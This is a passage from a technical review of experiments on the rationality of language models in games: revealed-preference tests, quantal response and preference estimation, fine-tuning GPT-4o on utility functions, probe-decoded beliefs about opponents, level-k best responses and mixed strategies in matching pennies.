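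Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. To calculate it, one reworks what the agent could have afforded with every budget shrunk by the same proportion, and keeps shrinking until no cycle is left. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains. In the example, each rejected combination cost 9 of the 12 tokens, so the index is 0.75. Perfectly consistent choices score 1. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a score of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency, because the index can miss a violation if a rejected combination cost exactly the whole budget.

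Language models have done well on this test. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in each of four domains (risk, time, food and sharing with others) and scored higher than people did in comparable experiments. The tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer choices to be more demanding. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that giving a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

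A high score rules out erratic choice, but the agent may still be following a habit. Suppose an agent ignores prices and always spends half its tokens on points for itself and half on points for its partner. It buys 6 points for itself and 3 for its partner in task 1, then 3 for itself and 6 for its partner in task 2. These choices pass GARP because they maximise the product of the two amounts. The agent may not have that goal, in which case its habit will lead to poor choices when the options look different. Even if an agent does maximise something, many utility functions usually fit the same data.

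Choices in games also depend on beliefs about the opponent, which GARP leaves out. Economists have a corresponding test for choices under uncertainty, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain all of an agent's choices. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have applied it to language models.

### Quantal response

The third approach is to assume a particular pattern of errors. In a quantal response model, an agent chooses action a with probability

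P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / Σ exp(λ · U(a′)), summed over all available actions a′,

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, the agent's behaviour approaches a best response. With two actions that differ by one unit of utility, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 95% of the time when λ is 3. (In a quantal response equilibrium, all players choose this way and correctly anticipate the others' errors.)

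The model assumes that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones, which makes it possible to tell the two agents from the start of this section apart. Let them move second in a prisoner's dilemma, after seeing the partner's choice. With λ at 1, they cooperate at these rates:

| | Selfish agent | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **After cooperation** | 12% | 73% |
| **After defection** | 27% | 27% |

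When the selfish agent cooperates by mistake, it loses 2 points if the other player has cooperated but only 1 if the other player has defected, so it cooperates more often with defectors, while the conditional cooperator cooperates more often with cooperators.

Lu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o with six sets of payoffs. GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the other player cooperated and 2% of the time after the other player defected, compared with 31% and 6% for people in an earlier experiment. Random errors by a selfish agent cannot produce this pattern.

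Lu and colleagues then fitted a quantal response model whose utility function includes guilt (a dislike of ending up ahead), envy (a dislike of ending up behind) and the moral weight κ from Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*. GPT-4o's estimated guilt was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for humans. A value of 0.61 means that each point by which GPT-4o is ahead of its partner lowers its utility as much as losing 0.61 of a point of its own earnings. Its estimated envy and κ were both close to zero.

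Unlike people, GPT-4o cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it followed a fixed rule of cooperating when possible. Their data are also compatible with strong guilt. In the most tempting of the six versions, a second mover who exploits its partner gets 90 points and leaves the partner with 10, while cooperation gives each of them 45. With guilt of 0.61, exploitation is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80 = 41.2, less than the 45 from cooperation. Guilt above 0.56 makes cooperation the best response in all six versions. Separating a strong preference from a fixed rule would require a more tempting version. If mutual cooperation paid only 30, for example, an agent with guilt of 0.61 would defect, while an agent following the rule would still cooperate.

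### Lambda as a measure of rationality

λ describes how closely choices follow utility. The first release of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* also used it as a score for strategic ability, but the corrected version withdraws that idea. In one of its games, a bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The estimates of λ range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

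These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of rationality. Doubling all payoffs halves λ even if behaviour stays the same, and the experiment cannot separate λ from the effect of the models' temperature setting. The fitted utility function also includes payoffs that the models never faced, taken from an earlier description of the game. A simple alternative that gives each language model a fixed probability of bluffing predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model in the comparison.

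The same paper's prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when the assumed utility function is wrong. The six models with usable data cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, yet the estimate of λ was zero for all of them, which implies that they chose at random and cooperated half the time. Their play was quite regular, but it did not follow the assumed utility function, which was based on the agent's own points, and the fit treated the whole discrepancy as noise.

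A limit on response length left 78% of Kimi K2's answers in the prisoner's dilemma empty, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. These defections reflected neither a preference nor a mistake by the model. The first release had described Kimi K2 as showing "strategic defection timing" and reported a λ of 1.10 for it.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

If a wrong utility function can look like noise, and errors can look like preferences, it makes sense to estimate both at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this with what they call the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function, apart from a constant scale factor, is

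U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + v · E.

X is the agent's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is an environmental outcome. The altruism parameter a is the share of the material weight m that goes to the partner's earnings. The agent dislikes inequality if q is positive and likes it if q is negative. The weights m, |q| and v add up to 1, since otherwise doubling them all and halving λ would give the same predictions.

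Five further parameters describe how choices depart from maximising this function:

- a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rounds
- the probability that the agent considers only the immediate consequences of an action
- precision, which is λ in the formula above
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action
- a lapse rate, the probability of picking an action at random

Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds. In the standard version of the public goods game, contributing costs the contributor but raises total earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, players who together contribute too little may lose some or all of the money they keep. In the common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a shared stock that can collapse. In each round, a player chooses a number from 0 to 10.

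The partner followed a programmed strategy, and the prompt stated its rule, so a wrong belief about the partner could not easily be mistaken for a preference. Each game had 500 scenarios with different stakes, lengths and partners. The models played 100 of these ten times each to measure how much their choices varied.

For example, suppose that each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, and that the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. A selfish agent that plans ahead contributes in every round but the last, because it loses 0.4 on each token now but gains 0.7 in the next round. A selfish agent that considers only the current round never contributes. An agent with altruism above 0.36 and no other concerns contributes even in the last round. A zero contribution in the first round suggests both selfishness and either poor planning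 or heavy discounting, while the last-round contribution depends only on the agent's preference and random error.

The models also took 15 tests of preferences, such as dividing money with a passive recipient or choosing between money and a donation to an environmental cause. Ten were established tests, and five were designed for the study. When not told what to value, all three models weighted their own and the other person's money about equally in these tests and gave the environment a high weight. In the games, their altruism fell to almost zero and their environmental weight was much lower. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because the models also earned more for themselves in the final round than the tests predicted.

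The models then played under 24 persona prompts, which described different combinations of concern for their own earnings, other people's earnings, inequality and the environment. One persona was indifferent to everything, so only the other 23 had intended weights to compare with the estimates. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the preference tests.

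These correlations are high mainly because the models got the broad priorities right. Estimated altruism in the games averaged 0.05 for personas with no altruism and 0.93 for fully altruistic ones. Finer differences were often lost. Intended material weights of one third and one half produced nearly identical averages, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

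To test whether the estimated errors helped explain the agent's choices, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the estimation. The full model, which estimated both preferences and errors, generally did better than assuming that the agent perfectly maximised its intended preferences. It also did better than a version that kept the intended preferences and estimated only the errors, and one that estimated the preferences but assumed almost perfect maximisation.

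They also used parameters from one game, unadjusted, to predict choices in another. In most of the 18 combinations of model and game pair, the transferred parameters predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a benchmark that assumed perfect play given the persona's intended preferences. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games. The transferred parameters also gave the observed choices higher probabilities than the benchmark did in every case, but this is a weak test because the benchmark gives almost no probability to any action except the one it ranks best.

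Better prediction does not prove that the model has separated preferences from errors correctly. A low contribution can reflect low altruism, heavy discounting or short-sighted planning, and a change in one estimate can compensate for a change in another. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one way to separate preferences from errors. They start by assuming that agents mostly maximise utility, and attribute choices to errors only when the data favour that explanation.

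### Fine-tuning on a utility function

Instead of inferring a model's preferences, one can try to install them. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on examples, to create two agents. One was to be *homo economicus*, who maximises its own payoff, and the other *homo moralis* with κ at one half. Each received 400 worked examples from the sequential prisoner's dilemma, with the reasoning and the best response written out. The researchers then estimated each agent's preferences from its play in all three games:

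| | Guilt | Envy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o before training** | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ***Homo economicus*, target** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ***Homo economicus*, estimate** | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| ***Homo moralis*, target** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ***Homo moralis*, estimate** | 0.44 | −0.01 | 0.41 |

The *homo moralis* agent came fairly close to its target κ but kept most of GPT-4o's guilt. The *homo economicus* agent lost most of the guilt, but its κ moved in the wrong direction.

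Training succeeded for the *homo economicus* agent as second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, where it correctly never cooperated. As first mover it always cooperated, which was a mistake given its stated beliefs. In the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it expected its partner to cooperate with probability 0.50 if it cooperated and 0.47 if it defected, so cooperating was worth 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which the first mover should cooperate. In the trust game, which was not part of the training, the agent returned money 55% of the time although keeping it always paid more, and in the ultimatum game it often rejected low offers.

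The *homo moralis* agent followed its utility function in one subtle case. In that same version of the prisoner's dilemma, players would average 50 points if everyone cooperated when moving first and exploited cooperation when moving second, compared with 45 from mutual cooperation. Even the moral part of the utility function therefore favours exploitation, and the rate at which the agent returned cooperation fell to 32%. In the next version, mutual cooperation gives 55 points and the moral part slightly favours it. Given the agent's stated beliefs, a κ of one half is too small to outweigh the temptation to exploit, yet the agent cooperated every time.

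Fine-tuning on 400 examples from one game changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal, but the model did not reliably maximise either utility function. A larger, more varied training set or a newer model might do better.

### How stable the preferences are

Premise 1 of the evolutionary models requires stable preferences that a utility function can represent. The evidence supports this when the model and prompt are fixed and the games are similar, since the parameters that Abels and colleagues estimated in one dilemma helped to predict choices in the others. The evidence does not support a single utility function for each model across different kinds of task, because the same models that shared generously in simple allocation tests played almost selfishly in the dilemmas.

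Wording can affect an agent's choices as much as the task does. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time on low numbers under the original instructions and about 65% under two rewritten versions with the same payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% under all three. The rewritten versions also dropped the word "bluff" and displayed the permitted claims differently, so it is unclear which change affected GPT-4o-mini. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each game and persona, so it is unknown how much their estimates depend on that wording.

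A "type" in an evolutionary model of language model agents is therefore better understood as a model together with its prompt and the kind of situation it faces. Instructions can create types with different broad priorities, such as selfish agents and altruists, but they are much less reliable at creating the exact weights that some evolutionary results depend on, such as a κ equal to the index of assortativity.

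## How models form beliefs about opponents and act on them

An agent with stable preferences can still choose the wrong action. It may best respond to a false belief, which violates premise 3 of the evolutionary models (beliefs are correct), or it may fail to best respond to a true one, which violates premise 2 (agents best respond to their beliefs). Both mistakes can lead to the same action and lose the agent the same number of points.

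### Stated and decoded beliefs

To tell these failures apart, researchers have to measure an agent's belief separately from its action. The easiest way is to ask the model what it expects. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, did this, but they also decoded beliefs from the models' internal activity. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which anybody can download and inspect, and told them to reply with a move and no reasoning. The models played three kinds of game:

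- Repeated games with two players, two actions each and random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability, which the model had to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
- A version of Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, with three players, one private card each from a deck of 20, and up to three rounds of betting.
- The Chameleon, a party game in which four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, does not know the word and tries to blend in.

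When a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that predicts some fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. Sobotka and colleagues fitted the weights on games where they knew the hidden fact, such as the opponent's card, and then tested the probe on new games. They read the numbers at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its move.

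The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, which the researchers decoded with a cruder method that did not use a trained probe.

A probe could do the inference itself. To check, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula directly to the payoffs and past moves in Llama's prompt. This formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting moves, but no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling which of two types the opponent was. Llama must therefore have worked out part of the answer to these harder questions. "Belief" here means only information that is available inside the model when it chooses, whether or not the model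 uses it.

Beliefs became less accurate when they required several steps of inference. When the prompt gave the action probabilities of two possible types of opponent, probes on the larger models picked the right type more than 75% of the time. When those probabilities also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%. It was also below 65%, and sometimes close to chance, when the prompt gave only each type's payoffs and the model had to infer how that type would play.

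### How beliefs change over a game

Bayes' rule determines how much each new observation should change a belief. In one of the prompts, type 1 plays action A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays it with probability 0.63. The rule multiplies the odds that the opponent is type 2 by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, each time the opponent plays A, and by 0.37/0.72, or 0.51, each time it plays B. The log odds should therefore rise by 0.81 or fall by 0.67, by the same amount in round 20 as in round 1.

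Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' belief changes with these ideal steps. Llama's decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. The correlation between actual and ideal changes in the models' decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. The models' stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than their decoded beliefs from the start, and they also followed it less closely as play went on.

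Under-reacting late in a game may do little harm, because moving from 99% to 99.5% is the same step in log odds as moving from 50% to 67% but rarely changes which action is best. It does more harm if the opponent changes its behaviour. The probes could also recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activity more easily than moves in the middle of the game. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end, but they did not test the models against such an opponent.

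### From belief to action

The researchers calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games if it had best responded to its own decoded belief. Llama's actual choices closed 34.4% of the gap between random play and a best response to the opponent's true strategy. If the stakes were equal in every game, an agent that picked the better action 67% of the time would do as well. Best responding to the decoded belief would have captured 96.2% of the payoff that Llama missed.

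The 95% figure exaggerates the problem. The comparison uses the probabilities that a model gives to the two actions, and a model always gives at least a little probability to the worse one. Even a 99% chance of the right choice therefore counts as a game in which best responding would have paid more. The 34.4% figure is more informative because it measures the size of the loss. (The researchers report the same pattern when they look only at each model's most likely action.)

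The result does not depend on the probes either, because the models also earned less than they would have by best responding to their stated beliefs. However, the prompt told the models that players might adapt their strategies, although these opponents never did. A model could therefore have described the opponent's past play correctly and still expected it to change in the next round.

Part of the loss came from Llama's bias towards the letter A. When action A was the best response, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When the best response was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first, so Llama was not just favouring the first option.

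The researchers also tried to change the models' beliefs by adding the probe's weights to the models' internal activity so that it represented a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, it had no clear effect. The decoded beliefs therefore seem to influence choices only weakly, although the probe may capture only part of a richer representation that the models use.

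Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more and reduced the letter bias, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. In another test, every prompt included the payoffs, and some also listed how each type of opponent would play. Llama found the best response more often without that list (94% of the time), even though its belief about the opponent's type was least accurate in that case. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type.

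Newer models do better. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests of stated beliefs with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, and with GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test, showed little of the letter bias, and their updating deteriorated more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini still had a letter bias, but towards B. However, best responding to its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, compared with 28.1% in games with three. Sobotka and colleagues made this payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unknown how much a third action would affect a model that reasons first.

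### Best responding to a given belief

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested the step from belief to action by giving the models a belief about their opponent. They used level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player follows a simple rule and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below. The prompt stated the opponent's level and told the model to work through the chain of best responses. Against a level-3 opponent, for example, the model should play at level 4.

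The researchers used three games. In their beauty contest, 11 players each choose a number between 1,250 and 8,761, and whoever is closest to 90% of the average wins. A level-0 player picks the midpoint, about 5,006, and each higher level picks 0.9 times the number below it, which gives 4,505, then 4,054, then 3,649. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on down to 11.

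The third was their own game with six actions. The row player's best choices at levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A in turn, so a model that takes one step too few or too many gives a different answer.

Most of the models could best respond to opponents at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models were clearly better than the others. Results were weakest in the beauty contest, which Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute to arithmetic errors. They counted answers within 5% of the calculated number as correct, and widening this margin to 10% often improved accuracy substantially. Even the wider margin is stricter than the game itself, because if all ten opponents choose the same number, any choice from about 76% of that number to just below it wins. A model could therefore play a best response and still fail the test.

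When the prompt described the opponents only as human, without giving their level, most models stopped at level 3 or 4, although many could go further. In 37% of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning worked out deeper levels than the one it finally used. In a version of the contest with numbers from 0 to 100, models typically played at levels 2 to 4 against humans, but every model chose the equilibrium when told that its opponents thought as it did. Stopping early against humans is sensible because people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead, so the equilibrium choice would usually lose.

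The models used shortcuts when the chain of best responses had no natural end. In the 11–20 game, the best reply to a request for 11 is to ask for 20, which starts the cycle again. Without a stated level to stop at, some models looked for the equilibrium and others chose a number at the edge of the range. In one run, o3-mini correctly calculated that every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average in equilibrium, then picked 15 because it was the lowest, although the equilibrium requires randomising. Each model used its shortcuts consistently, but models with similar scores on standard benchmarks used different ones.

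### Checking actions against stated beliefs

In many games, players at different levels choose the same action, so the action does not reveal how far an agent has reasoned. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, used four games without this problem:

- A modified 11–20 game, with requests from 50 to 70 and bonuses for asking for one or two less than the opponent.
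- An all-pay auction, in which both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12.
- A Nash demand game, in which two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, only the lower one pays out, at 80%.
- Ring 11–20, in which five players sit in a circle and earn bonuses for choosing 3 less than the left neighbour or 7 more than the right one.

In Ring 11–20, levels 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that extends the pattern of the first few steps by subtracting 3 each time goes wrong at level 4.

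Zhang and Sarkar scored consistency separately from accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 read each model's reasoning, without seeing the final action, and extracted what the model expected its opponent to do. A program then scored the action as consistent if it was a best response to that expectation. If the reasoning gave different likelihoods for several possible opponent actions, the program compared expected payoffs. An action was accurate only if it was the right reply to the opponent's true level, so a model could be consistent but inaccurate.

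The prompt gave the models either the opponent's level or 30 of the opponent's past actions. The table shows the percentage of accurate actions in each case, with the result for a stated level first.

| | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| **Qwen 3.6 27B** | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
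| **Gemma 4 31B** | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| **DeepSeek v4 Pro** | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the models knew the opponent's level, their actions matched their stated beliefs almost perfectly at all ten depths. Sonnet's errors, for example, came from forming a false belief and then responding correctly to it. Each step in its reasoning was usually right, but from the fifth depth onwards it tended to stop one step short. At that same depth, the prompt switched from describing the opponent in words to naming its level. Sonnet may therefore have misread "Level 5" as the level it should play itself, rather than reached a limit on how deeply it can reason.

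The low scores in the auction and the demand game are probably due mostly to the scoring, rather than to a failure to infer the opponent's level from its play. The opponent's past actions came from a quantal response model, so they were noisy, but the score accepted only the best reply to the most common action. In the demand game, a level-1 opponent demands 19 more often than any other amount, but only 41% of the time even at the lowest noise setting, which is the one in the table. The accepted answer, 18, earns about 5.9 points on average against this opponent, while 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that best responded to all the actions it saw would get no credit.

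The same problem arises in the auction, where noise makes it worthwhile to bid one higher than the accepted answer against some opponents, such as those at level 1 or level 3. Between 77% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the accepted answer. In the modified 11–20 game, Zhang and Sarkar describe 64 of 80 choices against the deepest opponent as errors, because the models asked for 70 when the accepted answer was 50. But asking for 70 guarantees a payoff of 70, while asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average. The results where the opponent's level is stated are better evidence about best responses, because the opponent's action is then known.

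### When an agent's play hides the evidence

In repeated games, an agent's own actions affect what it can learn about its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed this process sentence by sentence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model from early 2025. The model played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, against one of five programmed opponents. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

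The researchers interrupted the model after every sentence of its reasoning to ask two multiple-choice questions: which strategy the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. The table compares the results from before the model started reasoning with those from after it finished, over 50 games per opponent.

| Opponent | Right strategy named, before → after | Probability of best action, before → after |
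|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| **Always defects** | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| **Random** | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| **Grim trigger** | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat. The model's belief tended to change before its intended action did. Against an opponent that always defected, the belief settled after 29% of the text, but the action usually didn't settle until the last few sentences.

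The model could do well against random and grim-trigger opponents without identifying their strategies, because defecting is the best reply to any opponent that ignores the model's moves and to a grim-trigger opponent that has already started to punish. Tit-for-tat is a better test of whether the model has identified its opponent's strategy, because the best reply is to cooperate and the model has to detect that the opponent reciprocates.

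The model increasingly failed that test as the game went on. Its average belief that it was facing tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, and the probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up with the wrong strategy, it had named the right one earlier in its reasoning. Its confidence grew over time whether it was right or wrong.

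Some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. If the model wrongly concludes that its opponent always defects, that belief fits everything it has observed. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, the model's own defections prevent it from observing the cooperation that would contradict the belief.

To learn which strategy its opponent is playing, the model would have to cooperate once. If the opponent always defects, the model loses 1 point. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating restores cooperation and gains the model about 3.7 points on average over the rest of the game. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 21%. A best response in a repeated game has to include the value of information. A model misses this value if it settles on one opponent type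 and responds only to that.

### Can sampling from beliefs lead to equilibrium?

Agents in the evolutionary models need not best respond from the first round, as long as play settles into an equilibrium before selection changes the population much. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that play among a class of imperfect agents eventually does so. These "reasonably reasoning" agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and, after some initial period, come arbitrarily close to best responding to those beliefs in the situations that arise in play.

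Kang argues that language models behave more like posterior samplers than exact maximisers of expected utility. A posterior sampler picks one hypothesis about its opponent at random, weighted by its beliefs, and plays the best response as if that hypothesis were certain. If it believes its opponent is 90% likely to play tit-for-tat and 10% likely to always defect, it plays the best response to tit-for-tat 90% of the time.

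With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from sampling, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)², summed over all hypotheses g,

where p(g) is the agent's belief in hypothesis g. D is the probability that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.18 for beliefs of 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%. As the agent becomes more certain, the loss disappears. If all agents learn in this way, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

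The proof concerns infinitely repeated games and makes three main assumptions:

- The game does not belong to a class that includes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors.
- The agent's initial beliefs do not rule out anything that can really happen.
- The agent chooses among a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy, and its beliefs eventually concentrate on that strategy or on others that would give the agent the same payoffs whatever it did.

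The decline in updating that Sobotka and colleagues measured is relevant to the last assumption. With the two types from their prompt, an ideal observer's log odds move towards the truth by about 0.26 a round on average. An agent that always made half the correct adjustment would still become certain, but more slowly. An agent whose adjustments kept shrinking, for instance by half every ten rounds, would level off at a belief of around 98% in a typical game, and in some games it would settle on the wrong type. The measured games were too short to show which pattern holds. Even if the adjustments kept shrinking, the typical loss would be small, with D at about 0.04.

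The tit-for-tat games are a more serious challenge. After a long run of mutual defection, tit-for-tat and constant defection predict the same moves but call for different replies, so the evidence never shows which one the opponent is playing, and the assumption fails. A true posterior sampler would probably escape mutual defection, because it would sometimes draw tit-for-tat, cooperate and see the opponent cooperate in return. The model that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied instead became more confident and kept defecting.

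The assumption is also hard to satisfy when both players are learning, because the opponent's true strategy is then a learning process that reacts to the whole history of play. A short list of simple strategies is unlikely to include such a process.

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B in five repeated games, and the simulations matched its predictions. In the version designed as a posterior sampler, the language model only guessed the opponent's strategy from a menu. A separate procedure simulated candidate replies and chose the one with the highest value. The experiment is therefore better evidence for building agents this way than for the claim that an unaided model would act on its beliefs. Kang also proves that agents who only predict the opponent's next move and reply to it can be expected to reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that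 payoff-maximisers both defect, even when they would do better to sustain cooperation.

### Best responses with and without instructions

Models look most rational when the prompt tells them to predict the opponent and work out the best reply. All of the level-k results with a stated opponent come from prompts of this kind, so they show that models can reason this way, but not how often they would if nobody suggested it.

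Zhang and Sarkar's trials with past actions give some idea of how often models reason about an opponent's expectations without being asked, because the prompt did not mention levels or describe the opponent as a strategic thinker. DeepSeek v4 Pro's reasoning discussed what the opponent might expect it to do in 66% of trials, compared with 39% for Gemma, 28% for Qwen and 6% for Sonnet. All four models can follow a chain of ten best responses on request, but they evidently differ a great deal in how often they start one themselves.

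In the main experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the prompt gave the models a clear goal by saying that all players wanted as many points as possible, but the models had no room to reason before answering with a single letter. Supplying the belief did not make up for this, because they still had to compare expected payoffs before answering. The better results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that written reasoning helps, but those models were also newer and more capable, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

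A "type" in an evolutionary model should also include how the agent reaches its decisions. Two agents with the same language model and the same goal can earn different amounts because one forecasts its opponent's move before acting and the other acts immediately. Selection on material payoffs would then favour the procedure that earns more, and an observer who assumed that both agents were best responding would mistake this for selection on preferences.

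## Randomising when being predictable is costly

The only equilibrium of matching pennies is mixed. To play it, an agent must work out the right probabilities and then choose unpredictably according to them.

### Why the probabilities depend on the opponent's payoffs

In the following version of matching pennies, the row player (Row) still wants to match and the column player (Column) wants to mismatch, but the prizes are unequal. Each prize is a multiple of a base amount, and k is at least 2.

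| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

A player is willing to randomise only if both its actions earn the same on average. Row and Column must therefore each randomise with probabilities that make the other indifferent.

Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. These are equal only when p is one half. The multiplier k appears only in Row's prizes, so it does not change this value.

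Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when kq = 1, so q = 1/k.

Raising k from 2 to 8 should therefore leave Row's play unchanged and cut Column's use of Left from 50% to 12.5%. People don't play this way. In an experiment published in 2001 by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people in Row's position chose Top when k was 8.

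Choosing Top can still be a best response. In equilibrium both actions earn Row the same, and if Row believes that Column will play Left more than one time in eight, Top is strictly better. But Column can exploit Row if it knows that Row will choose Top. Column can then choose Right and earn 2 instead of the equilibrium 1.5, while Row's earnings fall from 1.875 to 1.

### Choosing a mixture

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether models can choose a mixture and whether they can carry out one they are given. The subjects were three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None is among the most capable current models.

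In the first experiment, the models played the game above once per conversation, in both roles, with k at 2, 4 and 8. Foster listed both players' earnings in the prompt but did not tell the model to maximise its own earnings or suggest that it randomise. The experiment used three base prizes and 12 versions of each prompt, which varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared. Each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies for each role and value of k, and each commercial model gave 360.

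When the models reasoned first, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8, close to the human figure. Their play as Column varied more. The table shows how often they chose Left.

| | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium** | 25% | 12.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 19% | 17% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 34% | 23% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 0% | 0% |
| **Gemma 4** | 16% | 15% |
| **Qwen3.8** | 2% | 2% |
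| **Nemotron 3.5** | 47% | 47% |

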